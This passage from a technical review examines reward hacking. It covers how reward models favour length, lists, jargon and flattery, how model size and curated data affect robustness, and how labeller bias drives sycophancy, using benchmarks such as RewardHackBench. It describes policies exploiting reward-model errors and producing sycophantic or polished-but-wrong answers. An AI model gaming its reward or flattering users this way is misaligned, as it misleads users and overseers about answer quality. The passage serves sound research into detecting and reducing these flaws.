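The last test measures whether a reward model prefers text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, the team calculated how probable an answer was under that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward over 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37 ± 0.02, between the smallest Skywork model's scores and similarity to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

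Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't change the answers, so its correlations don't establish what causes the scores. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They may all reward its style, but text to which it assigns high probability may also be better. There is also no clear sign that reward models favour the language model they were built on. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model had a correlation of just 0.06 with Qwen3-8B, and the smallest reward model had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model.

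### Do people share the preference?

Researchers need to know what people prefer before they can tell whether a reward model's preference has gone too far on an open-ended request, because there is no known answer to check against. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in answers. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the votes with the scores of four open reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

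The tests measure skew, which is how often the reward model favours the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority. Skew alone can mislead because people may share the model's preference. The models strongly favoured lists, for example, but so did people, and miscalibration was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration was over 50%.

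A reward model can favour flattering answers about as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. The reward models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on about 41% of those pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since three people may not agree on which of two similar answers is better.

### PreferenceHack

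PreferenceHack, a benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), uses paired answers to test one feature at a time. It has three text sets, for length, formatting and positive tone, and three matching sets with images. Each set has 80 example pairs for adapting a model and 920 for testing it. GPT-4o-mini added the feature to the wrong answer in each pair, so a model passes only if it still chooses the right one.

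GPT-4o chose the right answer in 3.9% of the length pairs, 48.0% of the formatting pairs and 92.4% of the positive-tone pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, scored 1.4%, 41.6% and 88.7% as a judge. Both judges showed a severe weakness to length, but the benchmark's published results include no trained scalar reward model. They also lack scores for the same wrong answers before GPT-4o-mini edited them, so it is hard to say how much the formatting contributed to GPT-4o's score of 48.0%.

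### Features nobody chose to test

Paired flaws such as those in RewardHackBench mix the effect of a feature with the reward model's ability to detect an error. Single-feature tests separate the two, and they can reveal an overcorrection, which is how researchers found the penalty for verbosity. But researchers first have to choose which feature to test. They had studied position bias in judges for years before Fein and colleagues looked for it in scalar reward models.

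A feature can spread in training even if the reward model doesn't favour it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested four public reward models on answers with and without the keyword "AI", and on average they scored the answers with the keyword lower. It then used best-of-N on a policy whose answers were better when they contained the bias. The same four reward models now gave the biased answers higher average scores, so the covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts that the bias would spread. Measuring the correlation on the policy's own answers would have revealed the problem but not its cause.

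Some recent methods search for unknown biases instead of starting from a list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used edited answers to filter possible explanations of a reward model's preferences, and found six likely mechanisms more specific than "length" or "confidence". *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) argues that errors differ between reward models, so it uses the model's own scores to guide the search for answers that it misjudges. The results for length support that argument, since a search only on DeBERTa would have found a bias towards long answers and missed the penalty in the other four models.

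## Whether larger reward models are harder to hack

Larger reward models tend to be harder to hack when the preference data and base model family stay the same. But size helps with some kinds of flaw more than others, and changing the base model or the data can matter more than making the model ten times larger. Released reward models usually differ in size, base model and data all at once, so comparing them shows little about the effect of size.

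### The original size sweep

Gao and colleagues ran the best-controlled test in 2022. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, then optimised the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They left out two smaller proxies that were barely better than chance and didn't follow the trend of the larger ones.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards. The two coefficients in the best-of-N formula changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β, which governs the later decline, got smaller as the proxies grew.

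A small drop in β can make a large difference. The reinforcement-learning formula puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · d. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20, and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. (These values are only illustrative.)

Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in β as greater robustness. They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever their sizes, and they found weak evidence for this. If they are right, size helps only by making the reward model more accurate, and a small model trained on enough extra data would be as hard to hack as a large one.

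The experiment is a limited guide to current models because a reward model stood in for human judgement, and most of the proxies were far smaller than the open reward models developers use now. The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so a larger proxy may have done better partly because it made the same mistakes as the gold model.

Aouad and colleagues avoided that last problem in 2026 by basing their gold model on Llama and their proxies on Qwen3. Their scaling law fitted well at all three proxy sizes. The limit they derive from the number of preference pairs applies to any proxy, so within their theory a larger reward model can't exceed it. However, the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, and it leaves out how much a large language model already knows about which answers are correct before it sees any preference pairs.

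Evidence from human labels concerns accuracy more than robustness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for reward models trained on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of preference pairs. Doubling the data adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the parameters. The formula didn't carry over to a different set of preference data, where behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

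### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, though it might be expected to find a reward model's errors faster. They tested policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

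This surprised the team. They suggest that training may only reweight the answers a policy already gives, in which case a larger policy has a better starting point but doesn't optimize harder against the reward model. They tested only two sizes and warn that a trend might appear with more.

Raychev and colleagues found more mixed results with language-model judges in 2026. They trained policies of several sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge. Larger policies improved when the judge gave its verdict directly, but when the judge reasoned first, they reached their highest gold rating earlier in training, so a developer would have to stop sooner.

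They also varied the size of the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters, and larger judges produced better policies. In a fit across 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, each doubling of judge size raised the policy's rating by 136 Elo points for judges that answer directly and 116 for judges that reason. A 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons. These ratings average the best five checkpoints of each run, so they don't measure how badly a policy overoptimises after its peak. Scalar reward models may behave differently from these judges.

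### Newer reward models trained on the same data

The newer *Skywork-Reward-V2* series includes seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. An eighth, experimental model used additional data. JudgeBench, in the last column, pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Base model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
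|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 61.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 59.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.1% | 67.9% | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3% | 57.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5% | 67.8% | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rises by 15 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, while accuracy on the easy ones barely changes, so the larger models seem to rely less on style. The effect of model size varies across tasks and benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the factuality score rises from 58.2% to 79.8%, but the score for following precise constraints rises only from 40.0% to 49.1%. On JudgeBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

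The developers also used the models for best-of-N selection on five sets of tasks with checkable answers. Performance kept improving as N increased, except when the 1.7-billion-parameter model chose answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each prompt had only 32 answers to choose from, so the smaller models might still overoptimise sooner under stronger optimisation.

The choice of base model matters at least as much as size. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama model scores 16 points higher on the hard comparisons. That gap is larger than the Qwen3 family's entire gain from a thirteenfold increase in size. The effect of the base model also makes the Llama series harder to interpret, because the 3-billion-parameter model is built on Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter model on Llama 3.1.

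In the single-feature tests by Fein and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model from this series sided with mistaken users much less often than the smallest, but lost slightly more accuracy when the correct maths solution was long. Greater size seems to have reduced sycophancy but not length bias.

### Up to 72 billion parameters

The Skywork series stops at 8 billion parameters, but *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one. Every model had the same learning rate and batch size.

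On three sets of misleading answers, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size, and larger models did better. The sets were the factual errors in RM-Bench's chat section, the LLMBar pairs in RewardBench, and OffsetBias, a collection of well-written answers that are wrong or off topic.

On questions with known answers, such as maths and coding problems, only the largest model improved on all six test sets as training went on. The middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. On tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences, more training data didn't help, and the two larger models differed little.

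Style may explain part of that last result. The larger models' choices depended less on length and Markdown, while some test labels still favoured longer or more heavily formatted answers. After the team adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on human preferences, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's.

The same work includes a simpler comparison without the StackExchange data, using models with 7 and 72 billion parameters trained on each of three public preference datasets. The table gives style-adjusted accuracy, with the smaller model first.

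| Training data | RewardBench hard chat | RM-Bench chat | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 81.3% → 84.9% | 78.3% → 81.0% | 78.9% → 83.1% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 77.5% → 84.5% | 80.2% → 80.2% | 81.7% → 87.3% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 81.5% → 84.2% | 82.2% → 85.7% | 83.4% → 87.9% |

Making the model ten times larger added about 4 points on average. The RM-Bench differences could be due to chance, since that section has only 129 prompts, but the gains on the other two tests appear with all three datasets. On a separate harmlessness test, the larger model scored lower every time, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

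Training on more data could help more than using a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the StackExchange pairs and then on HelpSteer2 scored 86.6% on OffsetBias, higher than the 72-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone.

Wang and colleagues also used the StackExchange reward models to optimise answers, which is closer to a test of hacking. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 256 answers from the same policy. On Arena-Hard, the larger model's picks were shorter and clearly better. On AlpacaEval, where the judge strongly favoured long answers, the difference was clear only after adjusting for length. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks, so people might disagree with the results.

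### The 20-billion-parameter model in RewardHackBench

Liu and colleagues conclude from RewardHackBench that scale alone doesn't solve reward hacking. For example, they write that the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model does worse on most subcategories than several smaller models, such as Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

Their results don't support the example. Against each of these two models, InternLM2 does better on six subcategories, worse on five and equally well on two. Several of these differences are tiny. Three of its six wins over the 3-billion-parameter model come from one or two pairs.

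InternLM2 does have a lower overall average than both. The number of pairs each model got right, calculated from the published rates, shows why.

| Test pairs | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (548) | 453 (82.7%) | 452 (82.5%) | 441 (80.5%) |
| Off topic (226) | 150 (66.4%) | 185 (81.9%) | 209 (92.5%) |
| Polished errors (193) | 170 (88.1%) | 164 (85.0%) | 163 (84.5%) |
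| All (967) | 773 (79.9%) | 801 (82.8%) | 813 (84.1%) |

InternLM2 matches the 3-billion-parameter model on the legal pairs and scores slightly higher than both models on polished errors. It scores lower only on answers to the wrong question. Without the two off-topic subcategories, it would have the highest average of all eight models, at 84.1%.

Training data may explain the off-topic scores better than size does. Only three of the eight models got more than 80% of these pairs right. All three were trained on Skywork preference data, though not the same version, and have at least 3 billion parameters. The Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters got just 52%. Doing well on these pairs may require both suitable data and a large enough model, but the smallest Skywork model also has a different base model from the other three.

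Large reward models can still fail often. The 20-billion-parameter model scored the gold answer higher in only 61% of the pairs with a missing legal element, and other benchmarks have found frequent failures in reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters.

### One family at two sizes

RewardHackBench includes two InternLM2 reward models, with 1.8 and 20 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says the InternLM2 reward models were trained on 2.4 million private preference pairs, so comparing these two is the closest the eight models come to a controlled test of size.

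The average rose from 70.0% for the smaller model to 79.9% for the larger one, a gain of 96 pairs. About half of the gain came from two subcategories. The larger model got 28 more pairs right on reasoning slanted towards the user's wishes and 21 more on answers to an altered instruction, but only two more on hedge stripping.

The larger model did worse on citation inflation, getting 53 of the 67 pairs right (79.1%), compared with 64 (95.5%) for the smaller model. This is probably not just luck. The smaller model made only three mistakes, so the models can disagree on at most 17 pairs, which would split 14 to 3 in its favour. With fewer disagreements, the split would be more uneven. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat understates how plausible luck is, because citation inflation had the largest fall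 of the 13 subcategories.

The fall might not mean that the larger model understands citations less well. The smaller model also got 93.5% on made-up sources, so it may give lower scores to answers with extra citations, whether or not the sources exist. The larger model did even better on made-up sources, so it may recognise fake sources but give too much credit to real ones that don't support the point. Researchers could test this by adding pairs in which the extra citations are relevant and make the answer better.

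The larger model in this family was also only slightly more accurate on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it got 29.2% right, compared with 24.3% for the smaller model. Both usually gave an elaborate wrong answer a higher score than a plainer correct one.

### What it would take to isolate size

Across the eight models in RewardHackBench, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the overall average is 0.54. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with a strong benefit from size or with none. More models of this kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't separate the effect of size from other differences between them, such as their data, which tends to be better in newer models of any size.

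Training data and methods can make a large difference between reward models of the same size. Two of the eight models, GRM-Llama-3.2 and Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, share a 3-billion-parameter base model but differ in both. GRM averages 74.2% overall and Skywork 82.8%. On hedge stripping, GRM scores 21.4% and Skywork 75.7%.

A better experiment would start with one family of base models in at least four sizes, all pretrained on the same text. Researchers would train each size on the same preference pairs, using several random seeds to measure how much results vary by chance. They would tune the learning rate separately for each size, since a shared rate may suit some sizes better than others. Repeating the experiment with a second family and a second preference dataset would show whether the trend depends on either. With four sizes, two families, two datasets and three seeds, this would require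 48 reward models.

The benchmark would also need more pairs. If two models disagree on 15% of the pairs in a subcategory and one is 5 percentage points more accurate, researchers would need about 470 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is far more than any RewardHackBench subcategory has.

To test whether size helps beyond improving accuracy, researchers could train smaller reward models on more data until they matched a larger model's loss on held-out pairs. They would then optimise the same policy against each reward model and have people or a gold model from another family judge the answers. If answer quality rose and fell in the same way with each matched model, developers could make a small reward model as robust as a large one by collecting more data.

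## How the training data shapes the weaknesses

More preference data usually makes a reward model harder to hack, but only if the labels are sound. If labellers favour a surface feature such as technical vocabulary, collecting more of their labels won't remove that bias. A reward model may also fail to penalise a flaw because few of its training pairs contained it.

### The value of more pairs

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of many sizes on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and policies optimised against them had correspondingly poor gold reward. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger ones didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, though this finding conflicted with other results inside OpenAI and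 may be peculiar to the experiment.

A small dataset also means few training steps, so the team checked whether the number of steps was the limiting factor. Training on the same pairs four times instead of once didn't change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many pairs raised it substantially. In a sweep with a 12-million-parameter proxy, more data also reduced overoptimisation, but the team found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of pairs.

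In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the achievable gain that combines the limit from KL divergence described earlier, σ√(2K), with a limit from the data. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of those answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about uncompared answers, so a policy that picks one of them earns only the average reward in expectation. To do better, it has to pick the best of the relevant compared answers.

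Let Z be the amount by which that best answer beats the average, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is never larger than the sum of the exponentials, so for any positive t

average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the average of Z to log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and with the KL limit the result is

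gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain therefore grows roughly like √min(log M, K). A developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win averages out most of the noise. For large datasets and KL budgets, picking the highest-ranked relevant answer gets within a factor of √2 of the limit.

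In this model, optimising a reward means finding the largest of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average. For 100 draws it is about 2.51, for 1,000 it is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is 3.85, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, the gain can reach at most about 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The corresponding KL budgets are about 5.3 and 9.9. But p, the share of relevant answers, is a simplified quantity that no one has measured for real prompts, so the formula is more useful for estimating how fast the KL budget should grow with more data than for setting its size.

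### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the Qwen3 proxies described earlier. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and built 300 pairs of answers for each. They then varied the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The results show the value of covering more prompts, but the experiment did not measure the effect of adding comparisons per prompt.

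For each dataset, the team recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached on new prompts. The law thus describes only this peak and does not cover how far the gold reward falls afterwards.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M or M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M, which explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, √log M fitted significantly better than log M, but the margin was small (97.0% against 96.3% under exponential reweighting).

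√log M and log M are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the two curves agree at both ends of that range, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. From 300,000 to 26 million comparisons, √log M predicts a further gain 57% as large as the whole rise in the experiment, while log M predicts 72%. That difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for millions of labels.

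Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on the test prompts, because no answers to those prompts had been compared. But trained reward models do gain there, since they generalise from the answers they have seen to similar ones. The theory suggested the right shape of curve, but it doesn't explain how a neural network produces it. The team used no human labels and trained no policies.

The smallest datasets in the fit are well below Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons, but the fit is close, so a sharp threshold there is unlikely. Perhaps recent base models need fewer comparisons to start improving.

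In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the peak reward still followed roughly the same curve. The noise was random, so it made the gold model's preferences less consistent without biasing them towards lists or long answers. The errors could therefore cancel as pairs accumulated, which can't happen when they all favor the same kind of answer.

### Why curation helps

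*Skywork-Reward-V2* found that ordinary public data doesn't behave like the gold model's labels. It tracked benchmark scores while adding pairs from an early 16-million-pair version of its collection. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise scores above those of the initial reward model, but adding curated pairs kept raising them.

Their curation started from Skywork's earlier mixture of 80,000 pairs and has two stages. In the first stage, human annotators check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They must verify facts with a search engine, and they have code run to see whether it works. They may consult language models but must make the final judgement themselves.

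Language models label a larger set of pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then predicts the human labels. The developers add pairs similar to the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about. If it gives the correct label a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

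The second stage extends the process to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The best reward model from the first stage scores each pair, and the developers keep the pair if the scores match its label. If they don't match, the developers use language models to decide. In another filter, the original label must also match the scores of a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

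The developers tested parts of the first stage by running one round in several ways. Adding pairs filtered only by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with language-model labelling without those examples.

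The way people worked mattered too. In a separate test, the starting score was 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other tools and the full protocol | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, which alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points. This may account for the entire gain in the first row, but the gain in the last row is too large. People who only read two answers can miss a false citation or a bug, and may then choose the answer that looks better.

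Some of the discarded labels were evidently backwards. When the developers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the scores rose again. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, an experimental model trained with these pairs scored 93.5%, compared with 86.5% without them.

An older reward model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1 but trained on Skywork's earlier data, scored 49.3% on the same comparisons. The new data is the most likely reason for the 37-point gap, but the two datasets differ in both size and quality, and the gap doesn't show how much each contributed. The early run on 16 million pairs is weak evidence that quality contributed. After training on 1.8% of those pairs, about 290,000, an 8-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the best earlier open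 reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The second stage may keep pairs with biased labels if the first-stage reward model has the same bias, because its scores will match those labels. For example, both might rank a wrong answer higher because it is a neat list. The filter based on human-verified pairs removes these pairs only if the people who verified them didn't share the preference.

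### Tracing a bias to the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such preferences in Skywork's earlier mixture, the training data for all four reward models in their rewriting tests. They took 2,500 pairs and recorded which answers were long, used lists or jargon, flattered the user, or were vague. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

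Bharadwaj and colleagues then compared these features with preferences on their rewritten pairs, which differ mainly in one exaggerated feature. Reward models tended to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36, averaged over the five features), while people slightly favored the version with less (−0.12). They suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

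A reward model could show a strong preference of this kind without exaggerating anything. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. A reward model that learns exactly this lead for jargon will always rank the answer with jargon first when two answers are otherwise equal, because any lead decides the ranking. People's judgements vary, so a mild preference produces a weaker correlation in their choices. The difference in sign between the two correlations is therefore more informative than the difference in size.

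By the reweighting formula, even a lead of 0.18 makes the version with jargon more than 30 times as likely as the other at β = 20.

The labels may be correct despite the imbalance, because the answers with jargon may also have been more accurate. Training on these pairs could still lead the reward model to reward jargon instead of accuracy, since few of the pairs separate the two.

To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The other answer remained the chosen one, so jargon, for example, now appeared in more rejected answers. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to keep the data from becoming too unusual. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

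Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, including drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The test has only 100 pairs per feature, so these rises could be partly luck. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did. The added pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, which pushed the models below the human level. Fein and colleagues attributed the newer models' penalty on long answers to the same kind of overcorrection. Putting the feature in the chosen answer in half of the new pairs would make it uninformative instead of a sign of a bad answer. That would be a better remedy where people don't mind the feature, but it would also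 discard real preferences, such as the one for lists.

The experiment shows that changing the data can change the bias. It doesn't prove that the original imbalance caused the bias, because the new pairs could have suppressed a preference that came from somewhere else, such as the base model.

### From labellers' bias to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when biased labels make a reward model favour sycophantic answers. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and pairs in which one answer agrees with it and the other corrects it. Their measure of labeller bias is

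B = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

taken over all such pairs for one prompt. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each of these logarithms equals the difference between the underlying scores of the two answers. A reward model with unlimited data and capacity reproduces these differences exactly. The agreeing answers then score higher on average than the correcting ones by exactly B. When B is positive, the covariance formula from earlier predicts that light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

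Labellers can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs and still produce a negative B. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The log-odds are about 0.41 and −4.60, and their weighted average is −0.09. Agreement therefore has the lower average reward, because the rare strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences.

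Real reward models don't fit the labels perfectly. Let ε be the average error in the predicted preference probabilities for these pairs, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average score is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, a B above about 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers score higher on average. B reaches that level if labellers choose the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every pair.

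This argument assumes unlimited data, so it implies that collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help. A larger dataset would only make the reward model's estimate of their bias more precise.

Labellers might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared beliefs is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. Researchers could test this by asking other people to relabel the same pairs and training a reward model on each set of labels.

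The evidence that labels shape behaviour through the reward model is uneven. The best-of-N experiment described earlier supports the claim that reward affects behaviour. It used reward models that were already trained, so the claim that labels affect reward rests mainly on the proof. Shapira and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

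Where developers can't obtain unbiased labels, they could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops agreement from increasing:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its correcting ones. The penalty needs a reliable way to tell that the user's belief is false and that an answer endorses it. A policy could learn to exploit errors in that detector too. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty.

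### Which flaws the pairs contain

Two of the 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues tested on RewardHackBench have very different weaknesses. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, is the older Skywork model mentioned above. The table gives the gold-preference rates for both models, with the three kinds of false authority listed separately.

| Category or subcategory | Test pairs | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | FsfairX |
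|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 226 | 92.0% | 53.5% |
| Polished error | 193 | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| Sycophancy | 210 | 85.7% | 74.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 140 | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| False authority | 198 | 72.2% | 81.3% |
| – Made-up sources | 62 | 85.5% | 83.9% |
| – Legalese padding | 69 | 60.9% | 84.1% |
| – Citation inflation | 67 | 71.6% | 76.1% |

(The off-topic figure for the Skywork model is 92.5% if calculated from its subcategories, a difference of one pair.)

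The Skywork model scores 38 points higher than FsfairX on off-topic answers and 9 points lower on false authority. Nearly all of the false-authority gap comes from legalese padding, where FsfairX got 16 more pairs right. The models were within three pairs of each other on each of the two citation subcategories. The padding gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models never failed on the same pair, they would disagree on 38 pairs, with FsfairX right on 27 and Skywork right on 11. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time, and any overlap in their failures would make the split more uneven.

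The reversal shows that the Skywork model rewards legal jargon more than FsfairX does. It doesn't show that FsfairX is better at detecting false authority, because padding changes only the language of an answer.

That preference fits what Bharadwaj and colleagues found in the Skywork training data, where the labels slightly favoured jargon. Of the eight models, this model and GRM-Llama-3.2, which was also trained on the older Skywork data, scored lowest on legalese padding, with GRM at 66.7%. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 has the same base model as GRM but was trained on the newer, curated pairs, and it scored 84.1%. The two also differ in training method, so curation may not account for the whole improvement.

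The training data may also explain the large gap on off-topic answers. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, the older Skywork mixture includes pairs from OffsetBias, a project that builds pairs to counter the biases of automatic evaluators. If those pairs resemble the OffsetBias test set from the previous section, the Skywork model's training covered much the same flaw that the off-topic subcategories test. FsfairX came out before Skywork published its mixture, so it can't have learned from it.

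The number of training pairs explains the off-topic scores less well. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was trained on 30 times as many pairs as the older Skywork mixture contains, but it got only 66% of the off-topic pairs right. GRM got 201 of the 226 right, while Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, trained on 26 million curated pairs, got 185. That difference could be chance, but the much larger dataset brought no visible advantage on off-topic pairs.

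The OffsetBias explanation is still a hypothesis. FsfairX is built on Llama 3 and the Skywork model on Llama 3.1, and a better base model may follow instructions more closely. Skywork's developers may also have chosen data that raised their score on the off-topic pairs, which were already public. The smallest Skywork-V2 model scores poorly, which suggests that Skywork data alone isn't enough.

Because the older mixture is public, researchers could test the hypothesis by training two reward models from the same base model, one on the full mixture and one with the OffsetBias pairs replaced by the same number of ordinary pairs. If the second model's off-topic score were much lower and its other scores about the same, the OffsetBias pairs would be the source of the strength on off-topic answers. Training a third reward model after balancing jargon between chosen and rejected answers would show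 whether the weakness to legalese comes from the labels.

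## Whether a benchmark score predicts what happens in training

A benchmark tests only for flaws that someone thought of in advance, but optimisation favours whatever scores highest, even when the high score comes from a flaw that nobody has described. A reward model can therefore do well on every subcategory of a benchmark and still have errors that a policy learns to exploit.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's answers is bad, that the reward model scores these bad answers above all the good ones, and that it ranks every other pair correctly. Best-of-N then picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

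1 − 0.999^N

If 0.1% of a policy's answers are bad, and a reward model scores these above every good answer but makes no other mistakes, the highest-scoring of N answers will be bad 0.4% of the time for N = 4, 1.6% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Yet only about 0.2% of random pairs of answers include a bad one, so the reward model is about 99.8% accurate on random pairs. A test set of 967 random pairs, the size of RewardHackBench's, would contain about two misjudged pairs on average, and about one time in seven it would contain none.

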